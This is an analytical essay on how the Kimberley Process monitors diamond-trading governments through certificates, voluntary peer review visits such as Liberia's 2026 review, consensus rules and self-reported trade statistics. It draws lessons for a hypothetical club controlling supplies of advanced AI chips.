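# How the Kimberley Process monitors its members: peer review visits, self-reported statistics, and what a certified-compute club would need

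## What the Kimberley Process certifies and how it checks its members

The Kimberley Process is an arrangement among governments to keep conflict diamonds out of international trade. It is named after the South African mining town where diamond-producing and diamond-trading states, companies and campaigners first met in May 2000, and its rules have applied since 1 January 2003. Each member government certifies the rough (uncut) diamonds that leave its territory and trades them only with other members. The Kimberley Process's question-and-answer page, *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, gives the membership as 60 Participants, which are states and regional bodies. They represent 86 countries because the European Union counts as one Participant. Industry and civil society bodies take part as Observers, who attend meetings and join inspection teams but have no vote.

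The Kimberley Process has no inspectors of its own. Its members monitor one another through each government's own reports, its trading partners' figures, and occasional visits by teams of other members and Observers. A certified-compute club, a group of states that supplied advanced AI chips only to certified members, would also need a way to check its members, and the Kimberley Process has used a cheap method for more than twenty years.

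The Kimberley Process defines a conflict diamond narrowly, as a rough diamond that rebel movements or their allies use to finance war against a legitimate government. The definition excludes diamonds from a field that government soldiers seized by shooting the diggers, and diamonds smuggled across a border to avoid tax. The Kimberley Process and the United Nations estimate that conflict diamonds now make up less than 0.1% of world production, but the figure is low partly because the definition is narrow. The controls still have to cover every rough diamond because, as the KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) explains, the scheme cannot tell one kind of illicit diamond from another.

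The Kimberley Process was designed as a club because sanctions on individual countries had failed. In the 1990s rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars with diamonds, and the UN Security Council responded one country at a time. From 1998 states could import Angolan diamonds only with a certificate from the Angolan government, and from 2000 the same rule applied to Sierra Leone's. Smugglers took the stones to neighbouring countries instead. According to the Kimberley Process's Third Year Review (2006), European customs data had listed Zambia, Rwanda and Gambia, which the review described as non-producing countries, as places of origin, and Liberia as the origin of stones worth billions of dollars. The negotiators therefore wanted certificates from every exporter and a ban on trade with non-members. Such a ban is hard to reconcile with world trade law, so several governments asked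 the World Trade Organization for a waiver. South Africa's ambassador to the United Nations, Kumalo (2003), reported in *Letter dated 9 December 2003 from the Permanent Representative of South Africa* that they received it in May 2003.

### One parcel, from riverbed to buyer

Alluvial diamonds, which diggers sieve out of river gravel, are the hardest kind to police because anyone with a pan can work the deposit. The scheme's core document, a 2002 text that UK legislation reprints as *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), recommends that governments license every small-scale digger and record each one's name, address and permitted area. It also recommends that they license diamond buyers and make them keep daily records of their purchases and sales for five years. Members need only take these recommendations into account "where appropriate". The other members ordinarily learn from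 the government itself whether the licences exist and the records are honest.

The exporter then brings the parcel to the Exporting Authority, the office the government has named to issue Kimberley certificates. The core document encourages the authority to ask for a declaration that the stones are not conflict diamonds. The authority issues a certificate, a uniquely numbered, forgery-resistant government document that gives the parcel's contents, including their value in US dollars. The parcel travels with the certificate in a tamper-resistant container. By issuing the certificate, the government vouches for both the contents of the parcel and their origin. IMPACT's *The Key to Kimberley*, published in 2004 under the organisation's old name, Partnership Africa Canada, stressed the claim about origin. It argued that a government can honestly certify a parcel as free of conflict diamonds only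 if its controls reach back to the mine. In 2006 the scheme's own reviewers complained that some members' reports gave no details of the evidence they required before issuing a certificate.

Countries that the parcel passes through must ensure that it leaves unopened. The Importing Authority at the destination must demand a valid certificate. The core document also recommends that the authority check the seals, open the container and compare the stones with the certificate.

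This is the first time an official of another government checks the exporting government's work. The official can weigh the stones and dispute the valuation, and members do so often enough that the 2006 reviewers called valuation disputes a growing obstacle to trade. But the official generally cannot tell where the stones came from, because scientists have not agreed on a method for tracing an individual diamond to its source. If a dealer mixed rebel stones into the parcel before it reached the Exporting Authority, the weight and value on the certificate will still match the parcel. Experts can partly remedy this by profiling the typical output of a region. After rebels in Côte d'Ivoire kept mining, Ghana, Guinea, Sierra Leone and Togo agreed to note the characteristics of their exports on the back of each certificate so that Ivorian stones might stand out.

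In the last step, the Importing Authority confirms receipt by sending the Exporting Authority the certificate number, the number of parcels, the weight in carats and the details of both traders. This should reveal missing parcels and forged certificates. However, review teams found that some confirmation slips came back with only the stamp and signature of a private diamond company. A few members routinely returned shipments that had no certificate to the sender, although they could have seized them.

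### What a member promises and how a state joins

The minimum requirements, which every Participant promises to maintain, are short. A Participant must:

- send a Kimberley certificate with each export and refuse imports that lack one;
- trade no rough diamonds with non-Participants;
- run internal controls designed to keep conflict diamonds out of its shipments;
- name an importing and an exporting authority, and use tamper-resistant containers;
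- pass the necessary laws, with penalties that deter;
- collect production and trade figures and share them with the other members.

Most of this is easy to verify from a distance, such as whether a country has the required law or has named an office. Internal controls are harder to check, and the certificate depends on them. The Kimberley Process conceded in its 2006 review that the core document gave little detail on effective controls, and it identified implementing them as the scheme's major problem. Governments interpret even the simple rules differently. Some pack the certificate inside the sealed container, while others attach it to the outside because otherwise nobody can verify a parcel in transit.

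A state applies to join by sending a description of its laws, authorities and procedures to the Chair, the government that presides over the scheme that year. The Chair circulates the description to the members within a month, and a committee of members advises on whether the applicant meets the minimum requirements. In 2003 that committee worked from documents. Amnesty International UK's *Conflict diamonds* objected that it had examined only whether countries had the requisite laws, not whether they enforced them. The check of laws also failed at least once. Kumalo listed Lebanon among the states that had satisfied the requirements on 31 October 2003, but the members later dropped it because it had not enacted the legislation. They readmitted it in 2005, after it had done so and a team of experts had visited. The 2006 reviewers recommended such visits for other applicants "where appropriate".

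### Why there are no inspectors

After admission, a member faces four kinds of check. It files an annual report on how it applies the scheme, which the Working Group on Monitoring assesses. It sends quarterly trade figures and half-yearly production figures to the Working Group on Statistics, which compares them with figures from the member's trading partners. It may invite a review visit, a routine inspection organised by the monitoring group. The visiting team usually includes representatives of three other governments, one from industry and one from civil society. If there are credible signs of significant non-compliance, the monitoring group can seek a review mission, an exceptional inspection that also needs the host's consent. If these checks reveal a serious breach, a separate body, the Committee on Participation and Chairmanship, advises on removal, according to the Kimberley Process's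 *Working Groups and Committees*.

Review team members do not work for the Kimberley Process, which had no staff at all until 2024. The scheme has no treaty behind it. Each government applies the rules through its own legislation, and no outsider has a right of entry. The scheme never had much money. Chairing it in 2004 cost Canada more than US$250,000 on top of the salaries of three full-time officials, and a campaign group, Partnership Africa Canada, helped to pay for experts from poorer diamond-producing countries to join review teams.

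But the founders did consider stronger monitoring, and the members argued over it for most of 2003. Trade under the new rules began in January with no agreed monitoring system. The April plenary (the meeting of all Participants and Observers) postponed the question to the October plenary, and campaigners said in a statement issued through Global Witness (2003) that they were "deeply disappointed". Amnesty International's *Kimberley Process at a Turning Point* (2003) says they wanted every Participant reviewed once every three years. South Africa, then the chair, proposed much the same thing, with support from Canada, the United States, Israel, the European Commission and the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry.

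India, Australia, China and Zimbabwe lobbied for annual reports only, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Big holes in Kimberley process* (2003). The trade magazine JCK, citing the Financial Times, also listed Japan among the countries opposed to going further. Decisions needed everyone's agreement, so on 30 October the plenary at Sun City, South Africa, settled for visits to countries that volunteered. The communiqué called it "desirable" for as many Participants as possible to volunteer by 2006. In the joint statement *Scheme to End the Trade in Conflict Diamonds*, Amnesty International and six other groups regretted the loss of a plan that could have covered all members within four years, but called the voluntary system a significant step forward.

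The compromise assumed that a country under suspicion would ask for a review to clear its name, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Agrees to Peer Review*. South Africa's minerals minister, Phumzile Mlambo-Ngcuka, predicted that a non-compliant country would lose business. Kim Eling, who led the scheme's work on monitoring, told the Mail & Guardian that voluntary visits showed the process was "not out to punish". Judith Sargentini of the campaign group Fatal Transactions objected that the countries that did not volunteer were the most interesting ones.

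The theory was largely right about who would volunteer. The Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and the neighbouring Republic of the Congo were the first. At the time, the Financial Times estimated that half of the DRC's diamond production evaded export controls, and many of the stones reportedly left through the Republic of the Congo. The Republic of the Congo lost its membership within a year, after a review mission. By the autumn of 2006, 42 of 45 Participants had received or invited a visit or a mission, including all five states that the press had named as opponents. The exceptions were Croatia, Indonesia and Venezuela. Venezuela was by then the subject of a civil society report alleging major breaches, which supports Sargentini's argument.

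A visit may not uncover serious problems. In its answer to the 2006 review, Thailand suggested that peer review could detect them only if the country under review reported them. The reviewers noted that Thailand had not yet had a peer review. But elsewhere in the same document, they admitted that the system at the time would have missed some cases of weak or total non-compliance because the teams lacked the time to investigate.

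### Consensus and confidentiality

Participants make all their decisions by consensus, the same rule that shaped the Sun City bargain. If they cannot reach consensus, the core document provides only for the Chair to hold consultations. One objection can therefore stop a proposal, whether it concerns a reporting form or the exclusion of a member.

The argument for consensus is that the core document isn't binding in international law, so a new rule takes effect only when each government writes it into its own law. A majority could not force a big trading country to do that, and an outvoted member might leave or quietly stop applying the rule. The 2006 reviewers called consensus the scheme's most important operating principle and credited it with giving members a sense of shared ownership. After Sun City, states that had fiercely opposed compulsory reviews ended up inviting voluntary ones,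 which is decent evidence for the reviewers' view. A majority vote probably wouldn't have got Chinese or Indian officials to open their files so soon.

The objection is that a government can block a decision without having to defend itself. The core document asks Participants and Observers to keep compliance matters in strict confidence, and full review reports have gone to a members-only part of the website. Hans Merket, a researcher at the International Peace Information Service in Antwerp, said in Jeweller's *Under fire* that observers also may not reveal the positions governments take in meetings, so everyone can "just simply say no" and use the veto without being accountable for it.

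Consensus and confidentiality are separate rules, though. A club could require unanimity and still publish the name of every state that objected, with its reasons. The case for consensus therefore doesn't justify hiding who used the veto. Confidentiality has to be defended on the grounds that governments cooperate more freely in private, and the 2006 reviewers reported that members disagreed about that even for review reports.

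No central office can break a deadlock either. For the first decade, the Chair's civil servants did the paperwork, and the files moved to a new country each January. From 2013, members of the World Diamond Council ran an administrative support office. The council's president at the time described this arrangement as the regulated working with the regulators. Benson, who writes for the council, recounts that the office had no policy role. A permanent secretariat opened in Gaborone, Botswana, in April 2024. It gives the scheme a staff and institutional memory, but the Participants still make the decisions.

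The main proposal at the Dubai plenary on 17–21 November 2025 was to widen the definition of a conflict diamond to cover violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies and other non-state actors. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) reported the closing remarks of Ahmed bin Sulayem, who chaired the scheme for the United Arab Emirates and counted 30 countries in favour, including every African state present. The EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine refused to support the proposal because it left out violence by states. According to JCK, many people involved thought the demand to include "state actors" was aimed at Russia, while African delegates saw it as a threat to their own sovereignty. The proposal failed, as did every attempt that week to choose a Chair for 2026. Israel had already blocked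 Qatar, Zimbabwe withdrew, and South Africa objected to another year of the Emirates. South Africa suggested that the secretariat preside instead, which some delegates thought would break the rules. The United States, which had led the Working Group on Statistics from 2009 until at least 2024, sent nobody. The plenary issued no final communiqué.

Everyone in Dubai knew who had objected and why, but this changed nothing. The rival camps issued press releases as they left, and the EU's statement, EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), gave its reasons in full, including its complaint that members had been unable to discuss Russian diamonds, about a third of world production. Publishing objectors' names and reasons would make a veto more embarrassing for a government with something to hide, but would do little to deter one that is proud of its objection.

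Bin Sulayem told the UN General Assembly in 2026 that the members had still agreed a series of administrative decisions during the year, and he recommended doing without a communiqué to avoid future gridlock. India accepted the chair in December. Under the consensus rule, members seem able to agree on routine business but not on anything that touches a large member's politics. The old definition remains in force, and Feriel Zerouki, the World Diamond Council's president, thinks the members are unlikely to reconsider it before the next reform cycle starts in 2028.

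## Liberia, 2026: how a review visit works

The scheme's routine inspections continued after the deadlock in Dubai. In March 2026, four months after the plenary ended, a Kimberley Process team visited Monrovia to examine how Liberia controls its rough diamonds. It was the country's first full review since 2013.

allAfrica's *Liberia Launches Kimberley Process Review to Strengthen Diamond Sector Oversight* (2026) called the inspection a "review mission", which in the scheme's own vocabulary would mean that there were credible signs of serious non-compliance. It was a routine visit. Eudora Blay-Pritchard, a deputy minister of mines and energy, welcomed the team to a "Review Visit", according to allAfrica's *Liberian Diamond Sector Under Global Scrutiny*, and neither article mentions a current allegation against Liberia.

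Foreign governments widely accused Liberian President Charles Taylor's regime of arming rebels in neighbouring Sierra Leone in return for diamonds, and the United Nations banned Liberian diamond exports from 2001 to 2007. Liberia joined the Kimberley Process when the ban ended. A review team visited in 2008, according to the KP Civil Society Coalition's guide, and another visited on 18–27 March 2013, according to the scheme's report to the UN, Kimberley Process (2013). The next visit came thirteen years later, in 2026.

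### The rules of 2003, 2006 and 2019

The members have written the rules for these visits three times, first in the Sun City compromise of 2003. The Kimberley Process's 2006 general review recommended a second round of visits. Return visits would concentrate on problems from the first report, and members would have four years to complete the round instead of three. The plenary revised the peer review decision at Gaborone in November 2006.

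The next revision took thirteen years. The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on the Periodic Review of the KPCS* (2011) acknowledged that the scheme had completed only one general review of itself. It set up a committee to run another and listed stronger peer review as a possible subject. The Kimberley Process' *Questionnaire for Participants and Observers* then asked governments whether the system was adequate and whether benchmarks for judging internal controls would help. The committee's mandate ran out in 2013 without a new decision on visits.

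By 2019 even the industry wanted tougher rules. Fischler (2019), then president of the World Diamond Council, told that year's plenary in New Delhi that the scheme needed a more stringent mechanism and should enforce its standards more consistently. The plenary adopted a decision on annual reports, review visits and review missions, according to the World Diamond Council's *2019 KP Plenary Meeting Reports Progress in a Range of Areas* (2019). The KP Civil Society Coalition (2019) called these "modest improvements" and doubted that the members would carry them out. It also complained that the talks had turned into an argument over whether civil society had equal standing with governments and industry.

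Benson's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process* says the 2019 decision requires visits to the same Participant to be no more than five years apart. That looks like a real tightening, since the coalition's 2013 guide said only that each member should invite a visit "periodically".

### Invitation and team

A visit still begins with an invitation from the host. The five-year limit gives the other members grounds to press a government that has not issued one, but Benson describes no power to send a team without it. According to the KP Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), some countries had not requested a visit six years after the decision.

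Team members come from a list of experts, for which Participants and Observers can nominate people each year. Nominees should know the rules, have technical expertise in some part of the scheme, and have worked on its controls in a producing or trading country. The team leader, who is also from the list, should have taken part in earlier reviews and ideally speak the host's official language and know its type of diamond sector. Benson gives five as the usual team size, with more if the team has to split up for field trips. No Participant or Observer may send more than two people. The team should include people from governments, industry and civil society, and the rules encourage including experts from the host's region.

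In Liberia, Alexander Novikov spoke for the delegation. allAfrica lists experts from the Central African Republic, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Sierra Leone, and representatives of the African Diamond Producers Association, which speaks for producing governments, and the Diamond Development Initiative, which works on small-scale mining. Even with one person from each, the team was larger than the usual five.

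All four countries are African producers, and there are good reasons to choose them. An official from Sierra Leone knows what a riverbed digging looks like and probably knows something about the traffic across the Liberian border. The 2006 reviewers wanted experts from countries with small-scale mining on as many teams as possible, partly because those experts would take good practices home. But these governments struggle with many of the same weaknesses as Liberia's and will host teams themselves, perhaps including a Liberian expert. That gives them a reason to be lenient, although nothing suggests that they were. To counter that incentive, the 2019 rules require experts to act in a professional capacity and not as representatives of their governments.

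The list also omits the World Diamond Council and the Civil Society Coalition. If it is complete, nobody on the team represented the diamond trade, and the only civil society representative was from a development organisation.

### The programme and the field trips

The leader prepares the visit, and the host's focal point, the official who handles Kimberley Process business, coordinates it locally. The Working Group on Statistics prepares an analysis of the host's production and trade figures. In the early years some of these analyses arrived too late to be useful, so the Kimberley Process review of 2006 recommended that teams receive them two weeks before departure.

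A visit usually takes a working week or less, but the length depends on how far apart the mines and customs posts are. JCK's *First U.S. Kimberley Process Review Visit Takes Place* describes a six-person team that spent three days in New York and Washington with officials and the jewellery industry. The 2013 visit to Liberia lasted ten days.

The 2026 visit opened with government presentations in a Monrovia hotel. Officials described better record-keeping, a structured procedure for valuing stones, tighter controls at Roberts International Airport, and campaigns to teach miners and brokers the rules. They gave particular attention to the centrepiece of the reforms, a digital register of mining licences. The United States' aid agency had supported the first version in 2010, and an upgraded version followed in 2013, the year of the previous review. The upgraded register handles applications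 in the order they arrive, which leaves officials less room for favouritism.

Blay-Pritchard told the team that the government still monitored informal mining poorly, that smuggling across the borders persisted, and that officials lacked the skills and transport to work in remote areas. A licence register does little about these problems, because it covers only people who apply for licences.

Novikov said the team had come to see "the reality on the ground with our own eyes". The team then carried out field assessments and held meetings around the country. Under the 2019 rules, a returning team must also address the issues in the previous report, so this one should have asked what Liberia had done about the 2013 recommendations. The press accounts do not show whether it did.

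A handful of people cannot inspect a country's riverbeds in a week, but they can compare its exports with what its mines could plausibly produce. The 2006 reviewers found that some teams had put great effort into this comparison while others had not made it at all. It is best at detecting a country that launders foreign stones, because that country will export more than it can mine. Liberia's officials were worried about the opposite problem, diamonds leaking into neighbouring countries. Leakage lowers official exports, and a team can measure the shortfall only if it knows how much the unlicensed diggers find.

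### The report and the follow-up

After the visit, the leader coordinates a draft that reflects the whole team's opinion and sends it to the Chair and the host. The final report then goes to the head of the Working Group on Monitoring. In 2006 a team had 30 days to write the draft and the host had 30 days to comment on it. The Kimberley Process review reminded both sides of these deadlines and proposed adding a day or two to each visit for writing, which suggests that reports were running late. If the same deadlines applied in 2026, the draft on Liberia was due around the end of April and the government's comments a month later.

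The original decision contained little about what should happen next. It allowed a follow-up visit where this was "necessary and appropriate", which in practice meant only in serious cases. The monitoring group filled part of this gap by asking governments, from the 2005 reporting year, to state in their annual reports what they had done about a team's recommendations. That year's plenary also held a special session where they could report in person. Most governments that had hosted teams in 2004 gave substantial answers, but a few wrote only that the recommendations were under consideration.

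Carrying out some recommendations takes money more than willingness. After the 2008 visit to Liberia, the European Community sent technical advisers to the mining ministry to help it comply. The 2006 reviewers had conceded that such help did not generally follow a visit. They noted one exception, the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a major donor was developing a large programme as a direct result of the team's findings.

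The 2013 visit also led to a public statement from that November's plenary, which noted Liberia's commitment to strengthen its internal controls and said that the country needed to do more, in cooperation with the UN experts monitoring it. No review team returned until 2026, so in the meantime the other members had to rely mainly on Liberia's annual reports to learn whether it had kept its promise.

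### When the scheme sends a review mission

A review mission can take place outside the five-year cycle. The Working Group on Monitoring recommends it and the Chair decides. The 2019 revision seems to have kept the rule that the host must consent, since Benson mentions no power to override a refusal.

The working group is made up of the members themselves and some Observers. According to the Kimberley Process' *Working Group on Monitoring (WGM)*, the Central African Republic joined the group in 2004 and Zimbabwe in 2012. Both were the subject of compliance disputes before or after joining. Botswana has chaired the group since 2019, with the European Union as vice-chair at the start of Botswana's term.

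Ghana's case in 2006 shows how an accusation can lead to a mission. After Ghana had hosted a routine visit, UN experts investigating Côte d'Ivoire concluded that rebel diamonds might be passing through Ghana into the legal trade. On the monitoring group's advice, the scheme sent an envoy on 30 October, and Botswana's president, whose country held the chair, sent his minerals minister to see the Ghanaian president. According to the scheme's report to the UN, Kimberley Process (2006), Ghana agreed to fix its internal controls within three months, while World Diamond Council experts inspected its stones. The plenary then decided to send a review mission by 28 February 2007 to check the results.

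The plenary made its decision barely a month after the referral to the monitoring group. But the warning had come from outside the scheme, from UN experts who had investigated the smuggling route from the Ivorian side. A team reviewing Ghana would ordinarily look only at Ghana. The 2006 reviewers had recommended that teams be able to examine regional trade in special cases.

Countries also host missions to show that they meet the Kimberley Process's requirements. A team went to Côte d'Ivoire from 30 September to 4 October 2013, while the UN still banned its diamond exports. It found that the country met the minimum requirements as far as it could under the embargo, and the Chair passed the result to the Security Council's sanctions committee. The same year, the plenary told Venezuela, which had withdrawn in 2008, that it must host a mission before it could participate fully again. The host's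 right to refuse matters less in these cases, because a government that wants to resume exports has a strong reason to let the team in. It matters most when a country is still trading freely and a close review could harm it.

### Sixty members, twelve visits a year

With 60 Participants and a five-year limit, the scheme has to complete 12 routine visits a year. In 2013 it completed five, along with the mission to Côte d'Ivoire. It had 54 Participants then, so at that pace each would get a visit about every 11 years.

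The scheme has carried out visits much faster than this. Teams visited 32 Participants between January 2004 and September 2006, and the total rose from 19 to 34 in the year between the 2005 and 2006 plenaries.

| Period | Visits per year | Participants | Years to visit every Participant at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 to September 2006 | 11.6 | 45 | 3.9 |
| November 2005 to November 2006 | 15 | 47 | 3.1 |
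| 2013 | 5 | 54 | 10.8 |
| Needed for the five-year limit in 2026 | 12 | 60 | 5 |

One year is weak evidence of the long-run pace, and 2013 may have had unusually few visits. The Kimberley Process page on the monitoring group gives no yearly counts, and its latest public meeting summary dates from March 2013. Liberia's thirteen-year wait is consistent with a slow pace, although the pandemic presumably delayed some visits after 2019.

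A limited supply of experts is a more plausible explanation for the low figure for 2013 than reluctant hosts. According to the Kimberley Process report for that year, eight governments, including China, Australia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, had invited visits that were still to come. Twelve visits a year with five people each would fill 60 places, and each would require about a week abroad plus time to prepare and write. In July 2006 the list of experts had 97 names. If everyone on it had been available, each would have travelled about once every 19 months.

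Many experts could not join reviews without funding. Experts whom Partnership Africa Canada helped fund had joined 16 reviews by 2006, and the reviewers warned that campaign groups could not keep paying. The first round of reviews also had a known deadline. It's not surprising that the pace fell once the money and the deadline were gone.

The interval between visits affects how long a violation can last. If a problem is equally likely to begin at any time, the average wait until the next visit is two and a half years when visits are five years apart, and five and a half years when they are 11 years apart. Treating that wait as the time to detection also assumes that the team notices the problem when it visits.

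### Do the visits find anything?

The most favourable verdict on the visits comes from the Kimberley Process's own three-year review of 2006. The review reported widespread agreement among governments, industry and civil society that peer review had been a great success, although civil society thought that it did not probe deeply enough and that follow-up often came late. Canada led the group that wrote the review, and most of the other members were participating governments, but the group also included the campaigners who had fought for compulsory visits.

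The reviewers considered whether visits had detected the main problems and whether they had led to improvements. Their evidence for improvement is fairly convincing. After visits, some producing countries adopted import procedures they had lacked, one government trained valuers so it could physically inspect every import, and another opened an investigation into suspicious trading. Some teams found problems the host had not known about.

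The evidence on detection is weaker, as their own example of Brazil shows. Partnership Africa Canada published a report on fraud in Brazil's diamond industry in May 2005. The federal police investigated, and the authorities suspended exports before a review team arrived in May 2006. The team found that Brazil did not comply with the scheme. Customs officers lacked training, and the country's Kimberley certificate was flawed. The team identified what Brazil needed to fix, and Brazil cooperated and invited it back. But campaigners had exposed the fraud a year before the visit.

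By November 2025 the KP Civil Society Coalition had a much lower opinion of the system. Its coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, told the Dubai plenary that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit and that others did not submit annual reports. He said too many visits had become "tick-box" exercises. But he also called visits the only way to check whether countries were meeting their commitments, so he was asking for more and better ones.

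Bamenjo did not name the countries or say how many there were. Liberia fits his description of the gaps, and Observers who sit on review teams are well placed to judge how thorough the teams are. His complaint about annual reports also points to a decline, since the 2013 plenary had welcomed reports from 54 Participants, the whole membership by the scheme's own count. He also objected that reviews ignore corruption, environmental damage and the insecurity that feeds illegal trade. Much of that lies outside the minimum requirements, so even a thorough team could leave it out. Addressing this objection would require changing what the scheme covers, which more frequent visits would not do.

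The favourable and hostile verdicts are nearly twenty years apart, and may both be accurate. In 2006 the members had just finished first visits to most of the scheme's participants, and many governments were still learning the rules, so a week with experienced officials could fix a good deal. Each return visit offers fewer easy gains, and the harder problems remain, such as the unlicensed digging and smuggling that Liberia described to its visitors.

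### Closed reports

Outsiders could test the "tick-box" charge if the full reports were public. In 2006 supporters of publication argued that it would make the visits more effective and the scheme more credible, while some governments thought hosts would cooperate less. The Kimberley Process review compromised: detailed summaries in a standard format would appear on the public website, and the full reports would go more regularly to other international organisations.

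The public still learns little because, Benson writes, the precise recommendations are almost never published unless the plenary includes them in its final communiqué. He defends this on the industry's behalf, arguing that many governments welcome visits because they get practical advice, that the discussion is frank because it is private, and that the aim is to achieve results, not simply to name and shame. He says countries in difficulty have usually accepted the programmes that teams recommended, though without enthusiasm, because they would otherwise have lost access to the legal market, and that most of these situations improved as a result.

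Benson's argument has some merit. Blay-Pritchard listed her country's failings in front of the press, but a junior ministry official might not tell a review team which border post takes bribes if the answer would appear online. But without the reports he wants to keep closed, outsiders can't check his claim that most situations improved. His argument also applies more strongly to interviews and deliberations than to conclusions. A team could keep its notes private and still publish its recommendations, along with the host's reply and the date by which the host promised to act.

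It has also become riskier to rely on the communiqué. The 2013 communiqué formed part of the scheme's public report to the UN, which summarised the visit to Liberia and the mission to Côte d'Ivoire. If members regularly go without one, as they did in Dubai, the public will lose the main way it could learn of the findings on Liberia.

India made compliance one of the themes of its year in the chair. Monitoring was on the agenda when the working groups met in Mumbai in May, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process Meeting in India to focus on sustainable natural diamond trade* (2026). The five-day plenary opened in New Delhi on 30 November. India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, called for statistics delivered on time, a secretariat with secure funding, better communication with consumers, and a gradual, voluntary move to digital certificates, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary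 on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). Ronnie VanderLinden, by then president of the World Diamond Council, wanted the members to settle the definition of a conflict diamond that week. His other priorities were agreed terms for natural and synthetic diamonds, a final communiqué, and a budget for the secretariat, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*.

Neither man's reported priorities included more frequent or more thorough visits, but two of VanderLinden's requests would still help. A communiqué could include the findings on Liberia. A secretariat with a budget could track overdue visits and maintain the central register of unfinished recommendations that the 2006 reviewers had asked the monitoring group to keep.

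## The 2024 trade tables and Dubai: what self-reported statistics can show

Years can pass between visits, and in the meantime the other members monitor a country mainly through figures that its own government supplies. For 2024, governments reported issuing 34,952 Kimberley certificates for exports and receiving 34,482 with imports, according to the Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary*. Each certificate travels with one shipment from one member to another, so the totals should match, but they differ by 470, or 1.3%. The close match is evidence of fairly good bookkeeping, but much weaker evidence that the diamonds came from the countries named on the certificates.

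### What governments report, and when

Before 2003 nobody had reliable figures for the diamond trade. People in the trade believed De Beers distributed more than 90% of the world's rough diamonds, but the company pooled its stones and did not report where each came from. According to Benson's *Revealing the dark side of the moon*, the Soviet Union treated its production as a state secret, and Russia had to declassify the totals to join the Kimberley Process.

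The third annex to the core document lists the statistics members must share with one another. Every three months, each member reports the weight and value of its rough diamond imports and exports, the number of certificates it issued and the number it received with imports. Twice a year, producing countries also report the weight and value of the diamonds they mined. Members should break the trade figures down by customs code and, wherever possible, by origin and provenance. Origin is the country where a diamond was mined, and provenance is the country it was last shipped from.

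At first, governments compiled these figures in different ways. After the Working Group on Statistics studied national methods, the plenary told members to take their trade figures from the certificates. This makes the exporter's and importer's records easier to compare, because officials in both countries should be working from the same document, but it also makes the records less independent. If the exporter misstates the weight and the importer copies it without opening the parcel, the same error appears in both countries' figures.

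A Participant that can't publish its figures must tell the Chair immediately. The working group reports shortcomings to each plenary, which usually lists them in its communiqué. Benson says habitual non-reporting is grounds for suspension or expulsion, but expulsions and communiqués both require consensus and can therefore be blocked.

The Kimberley Process publishes annual totals about six months after the year ends and may revise earlier years at the same time, according to its *Public Statistics Area*. Gaps in members' reports are hard to spot in these tables. The 2024 figures show South Korea importing almost 42,000 carats and exporting 447, with no certificates in either direction. Its officials more likely left the certificate boxes empty than allowed trade without certificates, which would break the scheme's most basic rule. The tables list Ghana's production for 2025 as exactly 200,400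 carats in the first half and zero in the second. They don't show whether the diggers stopped work or the ministry stopped reporting.

The US Census Bureau ran the working group's checks from 2009, and the US Geological Survey reviewed members' returns. The bureau built the statistics website, developed a way to flag anomalies, and surveyed members on how they reconcile certificates with their trading partners. Before the permanent secretariat opened, Benson wrote that it had a planned staff of four and that members hoped it would take over the statistics after three years.

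### Matching the two ends of a shipment

The group's main test is the mirror comparison, which checks one country's reported exports against its partners' reported imports. Angola's trade with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a good example because it is large. Angola exported 17.06 million carats in 2025, and an Angolan official put the UAE's share at 78.6%, according to *UAE made up nearly 80% of Angolan diamond exports in 2025*. If that share is by weight, the UAE should have recorded imports of about 13.4 million carats from Angola.

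The two figures will never match exactly, because parcels that leave Luanda in the last days of December reach Dubai in January. Angola exported 5.0 million carats in the final quarter, its busiest, according to the Kimberley Process' *Global Summary*. A week's delay would therefore move about 300,000 carats, or 2% of the trade, from one year to the next, so a gap of 10% would need another explanation.

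The working group can run this test for each pair of countries whose returns name their partners. Outsiders can't, because the public tables give each country's total trade and leave out its partners. They can compare only the world totals:

| Year | Certificates issued for exports | Certificates received with imports | Gap | Gap as share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 48,491 | 48,327 | 164 | 0.3% |
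| 2024 | 34,952 | 34,482 | 470 | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 30,583 | 30,469 | 114 | 0.4% |

The 2021 figures come from a Kimberley Process (2025) table dated August 2025. The 2025 figures, the latest available, come from the Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* (2026), dated 25 June 2026. The 2024 figures date from 29 May 2025. The scheme has since revised its 2024 production figures, but the changes in trade volume reported in Rapaport's *Russia Largest Rough Producer by Value in 2025 for Third Year* are still consistent with the original import and export totals.

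The gap of 470 could have innocent causes. Late confirmations and empty boxes in the returns, like South Korea's, are more likely causes than shipments in transit at New Year. Governments issued about 96 certificates a day in 2024, so the gap equals about five days of exports. Parcels in transit at the start of the year offset those in transit at the end, so transit could explain the whole gap only if 470 more parcels were on their way at the end than at the start. That is less likely in a year when trade shrank. If late confirmations and empty boxes are the cause, revised returns should narrow the gap.

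A small gap can also hide larger errors that cancel out. Suppose India failed to record 1,000 certificates that arrived from Dubai, while the European Union counted 1,000 import certificates twice. The world totals would match, although both sets of records were wrong.

The 2024 tables contain signs of such offsetting. Exporters reported 470 more certificates than importers, but importers reported 2.5 million more carats and $781 million more in value. Losing track of shipments would lower importers' counts of both certificates and carats, so something else must have made their carat total higher than the exporters'.

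Armenia may partly explain why importers reported more value than exporters in 2024. It reported imports of $2.07 billion that year, against $337 million the year before and $76 million the year after, but exported only $257 million of rough. Either Armenian firms cut or stored some $1.8 billion of diamonds, or someone entered a wrong figure. Such an error could be large enough to explain the difference by itself. The returns of Armenia's trading partners would probably settle the question, but they aren't public.

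Whether the totals match also depends mostly on a few busy offices. The UAE and the European Union issued 70% of the export certificates in 2024, and India received 62% of the certificates that came with imports. Ghana, Sierra Leone, Liberia, Guinea, the Central African Republic, Cameroon, the Republic of the Congo, Côte d'Ivoire and Mali together issued 256. A gap of 470 between the totals could include every certificate from these nine countries, and the scheme has most reason to look for conflict diamonds in several of them.

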